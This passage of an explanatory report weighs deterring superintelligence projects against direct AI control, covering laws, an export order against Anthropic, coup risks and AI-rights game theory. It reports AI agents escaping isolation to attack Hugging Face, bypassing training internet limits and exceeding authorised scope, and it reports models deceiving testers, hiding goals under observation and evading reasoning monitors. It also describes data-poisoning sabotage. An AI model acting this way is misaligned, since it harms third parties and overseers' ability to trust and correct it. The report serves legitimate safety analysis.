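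OpenAI's rules faced a harder test. Under its original framework of December 2023, as Karnofsky describes it, OpenAI would stop developing any model that still scored "critical" for danger after safeguards. On 1 September 2026 the company said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cyber capability, and it began releasing the model two days later. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

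OpenAI did not necessarily break a promise. The original rule applied to a model's score after safeguards, so the company could avoid a halt by judging its safeguards good enough. It had also rewritten the framework in 2025 to require safeguards while a Critical model was being developed, instead of an automatic stop. The preset level probably made OpenAI add protections, but the release depended on the company's own judgement of them.

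OpenAI also seems to have decided on its pauses by judgement after each incident. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In September another agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

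OpenAI probably gave up more through these decisions than any company had before under an if-then commitment, so they are evidence against the view that companies never stop. But two of the three followed an incident. Waiting for an incident is tolerable if the damage is a hacked website, but if the first serious failure is a loss of control, the company would be stopping too late.

Companies may also get used to things they would once have treated as alarming. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines rules that someone might have written in 2020, including a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and the post argues that companies should now pause as if they had made those promises. But its author chose the tripwires after seeing which ones AI had crossed, and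 a real rule from 2020 might have been vaguer or concerned something that never happened. The post's warning is still fair for any tripwire that a company can revise each year.

### Fines and audits

A law, unlike a promise, can impose a penalty that the company cannot waive. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

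New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. New York's larger fine would equal about half an hour's revenue. If the company saw a 50% chance of paying, the European fine would outweigh a gain of up to $750 million from breaking the rules, and New York's would outweigh a gain of up to $1.5 million. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. If breaking a rule raised such a company's value by 1%, the gain would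 be $9 billion, far more than either fine.

Fines can still make companies report incidents and write safety plans, because those duties cost little. They might not deter a bid for dominance, because a company that succeeded might no longer have to obey a court. An order to withdraw a model is a stronger penalty than a fine, but it works by stopping sales, and an intelligence recursion would take place inside the company, perhaps with a model that was never released. The AI Act largely does not cover research before release, and it exempts systems for military and national security purposes.

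The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no penalties. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might notice a recursion that an outsider would miss, which would help with the monitoring problem, but the accord does not oblige anyone to act on the auditor's findings.

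### The government's order to Anthropic

The American government had already shown in June that it could act much faster than any of these laws. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard and based on a copy of the letter, it threatened criminal and civil penalties.

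Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply but disputed the reason. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Officials did not give their own account, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order.

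The legal basis was also new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology separate from its weights or code. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had held that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order.

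On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access had returned the next day. GovCon Wire reports that Anthropic made four commitments to work more closely with the government, including giving it access to models before their release.

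In Abecassis's terms, the government's capability and will were credible, but it had not communicated a red line. Anthropic could not have avoided the order by following a rule, because none existed. The company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Other companies may still have learned from the episode. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the Commerce Department, so the request may have had more effect than it would have had two weeks earlier.

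The order would have been a poor defence against a recursion. It restricted who could use the models, so American staff could have kept using them for research. Losing its foreign researchers would have slowed Anthropic, but that was a side effect, and the department ended it within two weeks. An order meant to prevent a recursion would have to limit what the company did with its own chips.

### Seizing power at home

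Governments cannot always deter a bid for power, because the people who run them may be the ones making it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), think that heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to lead such a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

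Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and each of them may refuse. In an invented example, a plot needs 20 officers and officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If loyal AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real conspirators would choose their helpers carefully, but the example shows why Forethought worries about an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution.

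A model might also have a secret loyalty, behaving normally until the time came to help the person who had arranged its training. If it helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. The leaders of a company in the middle of a recursion, for example, could have AI far ahead of anything available to parliament, the courts or the army.

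Severe punishment deters coups as long as plotters expect a fair chance of failure. In the formula used earlier for states, p becomes the chance that the coup fails. If a plotter values success at 100, staying loyal at 0, and failure at −300 because it means prison or death, the plotter holds back when the chance of failure exceeds 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. Harsher sentences would lower that figure slightly. But if AI reduces the chance of failure to 10%, the plotter goes ahead, and can avoid punishment after succeeding by appointing the judges.

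Davidson and his co-authors therefore propose safeguards that would mostly make a coup harder. Developers should train their models to refuse to help with one, whoever asks, and the AI systems that governments and armies use should obey the law even when their commanders do not. Independent auditors should check models for secret loyalties, and strong security should prevent insiders from tampering with them. They also want developers to give several independent institutions access to the most capable systems, so that no one has exclusive access. For example, a legislature with AI as good as the president's could investigate what the president's systems were doing.

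Sharing information supports this, because a secret project is harder to hide if developers tell outsiders what their newest models can do, how they use their computing power and what instructions the models follow. A foreign government would want much of the same information under MAIM, but a company might share it more willingly with a domestic regulator or a committee of lawmakers than with a rival state.

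Wider access also creates risks, because each additional group with access to a powerful model could misuse it or let someone steal it. Forethought's remedy is therefore in tension with Hendrycks's plan to keep dangerous models in few hands. Access through a supervised service would reduce that tension, because the developer could keep the weights. A single national project might be easier to protect from foreign spies, but it would make matters worse by putting the best AI in the country under one chain of command.

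A dispute in early 2026 showed how hard it is to decide who should have the power to check how AI is used. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a penalty it usually reserves for contractors with ties to foreign adversaries. Pentagon officials argued that in a security emergency the government, rather than its supplier, should decide how to use the technology. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and in April an appeals court refused to suspend it.

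Both sides had a point. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, who might also be tempted by power. But a developer that refuses certain uses makes it harder for a president to build a loyal AI workforce, and the label made such a refusal expensive. Courts and legislators could decide in advance which uses of AI are forbidden to any government, so that the check would not depend on one company's contract.

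A human coup might also let an AI take over. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power through AI have to trust it with the task and can hardly have other people supervise it. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. If so, measures against coups also reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

### What a threat needs from an AI

A threat can influence an AI only if the AI has goals that the penalty would set back. The AI does not have to be conscious. If it plans ahead to achieve something in the world, deleting it, retraining it or taking away its computing power would interfere with that goal. The same threat would not influence a system whose only goal is to complete its current task and that expects to finish before anyone reacts. The shutdown-seeking AI that Goldstein proposed, whose goal is to switch itself off, might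 misbehave to provoke the penalty.

The AI also needs enough foresight to connect its actions with the response. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing systems have much of this ability. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests of working out what others believe. During safety testing, it hired a worker online and claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Such a system could in principle understand a threat, but the same abilities would help it avoid detection.

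Finally, the AI has to believe that people would notice its misconduct and could carry out the threat. In experiments that Salib and Goldstein cite, some models hid unwanted goals while they thought someone was testing them. A threat that works only under observation may produce an AI that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. Copies weaken the threat further, because if 1,000 copies share one goal, deleting the one that misbehaved hardly affects their chance of achieving it.

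### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, note that the law treats an AI as its developer's property. A developer can delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and has a commercial reason to do so. An AI that understands this has a reason to act first. They model this as a game in which people and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack. People can attack by, for example, shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI attacks by trying to disempower humanity permanently.

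| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. Only the order of the payoffs matters. The paper acknowledges that the relationship might instead resemble a game in which peace is easier to reach.

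A legal penalty would not deter an AI that already expects people to delete or retrain it, because it loses nothing more by committing a crime. As in RAND's objection to MAIM, S equals M in the earlier formula, so no chance of punishment is high enough.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want to raise S, the value of good behaviour. They first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or have their goals forcibly changed. People could still make an AI work for them but would treat it better, so if it obeyed, it would receive 1,500 and they would receive 3,500. Obeying would then be better for the AI than fighting, which brings it 1,000. But this depends heavily on the numbers. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave it alone. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999 in total instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy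 both. The AI would also know that people might withdraw the right whenever it became inconvenient.

Their own proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Small contracts could work, because each one leaves both sides better off and gives them a reason to expect another. For example, people might give an AI some computing power to use for its own goals, and in return it might develop a cancer drug.

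Suppose that trade adds 500 a year to each side's 3,000. If the trade lasts more than four years, peace is worth over 5,000, which is more than even a successful surprise attack would bring. The AI then has a reason to behave well even if no one would catch it misbehaving. But it has to expect the trade to last that long. If it thinks its developer will replace it after two years, peace is worth only 4,000 and attacking is still better.

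Trade does not remove the danger completely. If one side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still its better choice, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights could help by letting each side know what to expect from the other, and that a history of small deals would build trust. An AI with property could buy weapons or more computing power, so Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny it rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve itself.

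### An AI that could win

The proposal works best for moderately powerful AI, within a wide range around human level. Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful system would have no reason to cooperate, because it could attack with almost no losses and would need nothing from people. In their model, the incentive to avoid war comes from what the war would destroy, so it disappears as those losses approach zero. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% of the original total on average. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that.

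If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, it could expect to get 76% of everything from a war, so people would have to offer it at least that much to keep the peace. If it were certain to win without destroying anything, no offer would be enough. Threats also fail as victory becomes certain. Assuming that failure was worth nothing to it, an AI with a 99% chance of success would hold back only if good behaviour were worth at least 99% as much to it as victory.

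Salib and Goldstein reply that even a superintelligence might take a long time to become that powerful. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, an AI could gain by leaving some jobs to people even if it did every job better. If its computing power were scarce, the AI would do better to use that power for research and let people maintain the datacentres.

However, comparative advantage shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking the land and electricity they use. A superintelligence that could build its own maintenance robots might gain more from using that electricity itself than from people's work. The authors concede that the rights would do little good once people had nothing useful left to offer.

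An AI that is still improving creates a further problem, because it can expect a better bargain once it is stronger and cannot easily promise not to demand one. People who foresee this have reason to shut it down while they can, and the AI has reason to hide how fast it is improving. Denying it a right to improve itself would help only if people could detect and stop the improvement, but during recursive self-improvement its developers would have given it the job of improving AI.

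## Is deterrence more tractable than direct control?

Threats would not deter an AI that is sure of winning, so deterrence has to work on the people who would build such an AI, before they finish it. Supporters of deterrence think this is more tractable than direct control, meaning that effort put into it is more likely to succeed. Nobody has tried either method on a superintelligence, and each affects how well the other would work.

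### The argument for deterrence

The argument draws mainly on Hendrycks and colleagues and has four premises:

1. Control of an AI far more capable than people may have to work the first time.
2. States and companies respond to incentives that others already understand.
3. The path to superintelligence runs through large, visible facilities.
4. One threat covers both an owner who would dominate everyone else and an AI that nobody controls.

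If these claims are true, a government that does not know how to make a superintelligence safe can still give those building one a reason to stop.

The claim that control may get only one attempt is strong for the last stage of development. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people who lose control of an intelligence recursion cannot go back to a safer configuration. Engineers may also get little practice beforehand. MIRI gives the example of the board game Go, where within a year computers went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If skill at AI research rose as quickly, engineers would have little time to study systems almost beyond their control.

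Even good methods would often fail if they had to work at every step. Suppose a recursion produces ten generations of AI, and engineers have a 98% chance of keeping control of each. The chance that they keep control of all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

Deterrence has a similar weakness, though, because it fails completely if it prevents nine bids for dominance but not the tenth. Its advantage is that governments have centuries of experience threatening each other, and if a rival ignores an early warning, they can still try a stronger one. Engineers can also learn from failures, but only those of AIs weak enough to be stopped.

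People know more about how governments and companies respond to penalties than about how a superintelligence would behave, but that knowledge doesn't establish how large a penalty must be. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. In an AI race, Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Leaders willing to take that risk still respond to incentives, but a threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter them.

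Hendrycks and colleagues also class much of the work of deterrence as a "wicked" problem, one with no clear boundaries and no final solution. Preparing a cyberattack on a datacentre is a well-defined task, but agreeing on thresholds, watching rivals and updating verification as AI changes are not. Hendrycks and colleagues describe controlling a recursion in the same way, comparing it to steering a large institution that can drift away from its mission. So they treat deterrence as more familiar than control, but not as a simpler kind of problem.

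The premise about visible facilities holds for now. The same paper estimates that burying a large datacentre would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, so a state could hardly protect a leading project quickly. But the premise depends on dangerous projects still needing huge numbers of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that once AIs can automate AI research, a state might break out of a standoff very quickly even with limited computing power. Countries might then have to delete those AIs and go back to weaker ones, and checking that they had done so would be difficult.

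Perhaps the best reason to prefer deterrence is that a single threat can stop a project before its AI escapes control or is used to dominate others. Better control reduces the first danger but makes the AI a better tool for domination. *Against racing to AGI* lists five catastrophic risks from advanced AI: takeover by a misaligned system, misuse by whoever controls an aligned one, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AIs that behave as intended. Technical alignment alone removes only the first.

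This advantage also depends on rivals fearing loss of control for its own sake. Suppose the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. If neither government took loss of control seriously, neither would have much reason to threaten the other's project, and both could lose control of what they built.

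### The argument against

The main objection is that deterrence only delays the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and write that the standoff is not meant to last for decades. It might not last even one decade. If a standoff has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten years. The yearly risk could rise, because each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can then repair. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether states would eventually run out of ways to sabotage each other.

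The extra time is valuable only if someone uses it. Delaney, who put the chance of the whole sequence of events at about 25%, compares the outcomes by multiplying the chance of solving alignment by the value of the future that follows. A successful standoff gives more time to solve alignment and leads to a future the United States and China share, while an American race lacks that extra time and leads to a future the United States dominates.

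Suppose an American official thinks a shared future is worth 80% as much as an American-led one, and puts the chance of solving alignment in a race at 60%. The standoff is better only if the extra time raises that chance above 75%, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. This calculation leaves out the risk of war. Someone who values the two futures equally would prefer the standoff if the extra time raised the chance by any amount. Two reasonable people can therefore agree on the evidence about alignment and still favor opposite policies.

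Critics also object that deterrence requires knowledge that only direct control was supposed to need. A government that wants to stop a dangerous project has to know which capabilities are dangerous and how close the project is to having them. Developers need the same knowledge to control their own systems. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target.

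Deterrence is easier than control in one respect, because it requires less knowledge of the AI. A government trying to deter a project has to judge roughly what the AI could do, but engineers trying to control it also have to know what it will do, including in situations that nobody has tested. A foreign government can decide that a system is too powerful to tolerate without understanding its goals. However, it has much less access to the system than the engineers do.

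Deterrence can also fail by leading to war, since a threat that doesn't work may end in an attack on a nuclear power. Most failures of control research only waste some researchers' time, provided they find out that an alignment method doesn't work before relying on it.

Unless states permanently give up superintelligence, someone will eventually have to control a superintelligent system, as in the supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. A ban would have to hold for as long as anyone could build such a system. If a standoff lasted twenty years without progress on control, engineers would still face the same problem, probably with faster chips and better algorithms.

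### The state of direct control in 2026

If control research were advancing quickly, there would be less need to risk a war for extra time. One encouraging result came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, seeking power and revealing private information.

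Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results so they could build on each other's work. They could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method was disqualified if it made the target model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

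According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score, depending on the failure. On deception they closed an average of 85%, while ideas from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage because they could try more than a hundred methods, while the humans could not revise theirs after a test. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, so a laboratory could afford to run very large numbers of agents.

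The improvements also carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. A method that works only on its own test would be useless for control. Chen and colleagues found that results did not generalise when agents optimised for a single benchmark, so they used three to five benchmarks for each failure.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours helping to align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If each generation of AI could align the next in this way, control might keep up with an intelligence recursion. However, the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 156 and 158. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 were 16 points apart, and a recursion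 might produce jumps larger than that.

Researchers also already knew how to measure the ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn that a new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to improve. Some failures might appear only after an AI had worked for days, and each attempt to fix them would take far longer than half an hour. They therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They did not test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, although none of these became a reported result.

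MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which predates these results, accepts that automated alignment research might work and so shorten the pause it proposes. But such research would need either aligned early AIs or people able to get useful work out of misaligned ones, and much more caution than the industry showed. The draft notes that no company had published a detailed plan for doing this research. The 2026 experiments show that AIs can do some of the work, but nobody yet knows whether they can do the parts that humans cannot check.

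Anthropic also rates the danger from its own models. In 2025 it judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Such a rating depends on evidence that can be thin, as the company's survey of 16 employees about Opus 4.6 shows. A low rating for one model is also weak evidence about a much more capable successor.

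The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, is strong evidence on the other side. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems between 11 and 13 July. Nobody had asked for the attack, and it had nothing to do with seizing power. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

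Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A delay that long would be serious during a fast recursion. It is also a problem for deterrence, because a foreign government that suffered such an attack might have spent that week wondering whether the United States had ordered it.

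Still, OpenAI contained the agents and used the incident to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Engineers normally make a technology safer by learning from failures in this way, which works as long as the failures are survivable.

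A model with a perfect score over 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI also designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and the next failure may look different. OpenAI shelved the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model acted outside its authorised scope.

Engineers also lost some of their ability to see what a model is doing. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. In Astra's model card, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could do this compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall in tests, but concluded that models of this class could evade such monitoring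 under adversarial conditions.

Part of the concern was about Astra's "looped" architecture, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so that the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

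Such a standard would require companies to give up a possible advantage and trust their competitors to do the same, so direct control also has a coordination problem. A company may know how to keep its models readable and still abandon the method because a rival's unreadable model is cheaper or more capable. In that case, outside pressure on all the companies would do more for control than another technical discovery.

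### How each approach affects the other

*Against racing to AGI* explains the value of extra time with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The safety range is the level of capability a developer can handle safely, and the capability frontier is the level the developer has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, and development is safe as long as the frontier stays below it. When the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to be able to stop, an ability Carlsmith calls capability restraint.

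Much safety research, such as tests that reveal dangerous models, is useful only if developers can hold those models back. The paper argues that a race makes this much harder. If deterrence gave every state a reason to stop at the same point, many existing safety tests would be more useful.

An invented example shows how much time deterrence might add. Suppose a developer's AI has reached capability level 50, and the developer can safely handle systems up to level 60. If capability rises by 10 levels a year and the safe limit rises by 4, capability reaches the limit in 20 months. If deterrence halves capability growth to 5 levels a year, reaching the limit takes ten years.

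That assumes safety research continues at the same speed, which it may not. Researchers need advanced models to study, and increasingly to help with their work, as the automated researchers did. If the slowdown also halved safety progress to 2 levels a year, the gap would close in three years and four months. Deterrence would still double the time available, but most of the benefit would be gone.

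*Against racing to AGI* responds that slower development gives researchers more time with each generation of models. If AI advances twice as fast, a new model replaces the old one in half the time, so researchers learn less at each level of capability. This is probably right for work that consists of studying a particular model, but it is less convincing where researchers need the next model's abilities to make any progress.

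Deterrence could also make safety work worse by making it secret. A government that hid its most advanced project from saboteurs would lose the outside reviewers, rival laboratories and academic researchers who now find some of the faults in AI systems. Hugging Face's public announcement in July, for example, came before OpenAI had found out what its agents had done. A secret state project would be less likely to report an escape, and other states would be less likely to help contain it.

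Another conflict concerns computer security. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale, on which a developer at level 5 can resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. MAIM needs security between their current level and level 5, strong enough to stop terrorists but not superpowers. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not aim for level 5.

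Nobody knows whether a stable middle level of security exists. A criminal group might buy or copy a superpower's methods, and AI is making skilled hacking easier. Security also matters for direct control, because the barriers that keep thieves from taking a model's weights also help keep the model from copying itself elsewhere. A company that left its systems open to foreign saboteurs might also leave them open to its own AI.

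Some kinds of sabotage would interfere with control more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could poison a rival's training data or corrupt a model's weights, and that the unpredictability of training would help hide the attack. The attack is meant to make the model perform badly, but it could also weaken the model's safety training while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. Engineers who saw strange behaviour would have to consider sabotage as well as their own mistakes, which would make the cause harder to find. For safety, cutting off a datacentre's power is a much better form of sabotage.

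Delaney shows that MAIM and an American race call for very different policies. Someone who prefers MAIM would want datacentres in remote places and contingency plans for disabling foreign ones, while someone who prefers the race would want hardened datacentres, training spread over many sites and a public promise to retaliate. A government that partly followed both strategies would get an expensive project that frightened its rivals and was still easy to attack.

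Other measures help under either strategy and are also the least likely to start a war. Delaney names research on verification and alignment, and efforts to make the US government more aware of AI risks so that it watches domestic projects more closely. Verification would let states enforce a pause if they decided on one, and better alignment methods would shorten the pause they needed.

### A worked comparison

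A simple calculation can show when deterrence is worth its dangers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some state or company tries to build a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that control fails if it does. The risk of losing control is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If deterrence cuts the chance of an attempt to 20% and, by giving researchers more time, cuts the chance of failure to 15%, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%.

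Deterrence has then removed 7 percentage points of risk. It is worthwhile only if the risk of war it adds, weighted by how bad the war would be, is less than that. If a war would be as bad as losing control of a superintelligence, deterrence must add less than 7 points to the chance of war. If a war would be half as bad, the limit is 14 points.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps the same starting point and varies what deterrence and control research achieve.

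| Case | Chance of an attempt | Chance that control fails | Combined risk | Points of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrence | 50% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Control research halves the failure rate, without deterrence | 50% | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Deterrence works as intended | 20% | 15% | 3% | 7 |
| Deterrence only postpones the attempt | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| Deterrence stops careful developers but not reckless or secret ones | 20% | 40% | 8% | 2 |
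| Deterrence works and better methods halve the remaining failure rate | 20% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 8.5 |

Without any threats, control research would have to cut the failure rate from 20% to 6% to do as much good as deterrence. That is a large improvement, but pursuing it would carry almost no risk of war. If deterrence only postpones the attempt, it does less good than halving the failure rate, and it may still start a war.

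Deterrence might make it more likely that any remaining attempt comes from a reckless developer. Cautious governments would be the first to give in to a threat, leaving attempts by the governments that cared least about danger and by hidden projects without outside checks. If control failed in half of those attempts, the combined risk would be back at 10%, the same as without the threats.

The calculation also leaves out dominance, and so understates the benefit of deterrence. Without deterrence, there is a 40% chance that someone builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it (0.5 × 0.8). With deterrence, the chance is 17% (0.2 × 0.85). If each of these outcomes leads to dominance by one owner, and this is a quarter as bad as losing control, deterrence reduces the total weighted risk from 20 points to 7.25, a drop of nearly 13 points instead of 7. Better control slightly increases the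 risk of dominance, because it makes an owner more likely to end up with an obedient superintelligence.

On the other side, the example ignores the medicines and other benefits that a delay would postpone. It treats the future as a single attempt, although several developers might try, and a state that held back one year might go ahead the next. It also counts only the war risk that deterrence adds, which depends on the alternative. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates threatened sabotage as high risk for war and medium for loss of control, an American national race to superintelligence as high for both, and leaving AI mostly to companies as medium for war and high for loss of control. On those ratings, deterrence has a lower risk of loss of control than a national race and the same risk of war. Compared with leaving AI to companies, it lowers the risk of loss of control but raises the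 risk of war.

Even the favourable case leaves a lot of risk. Compton would have called off the atomic test if the danger had been above three in a million, and a 3% chance of losing control of a superintelligence is ten thousand times that limit.
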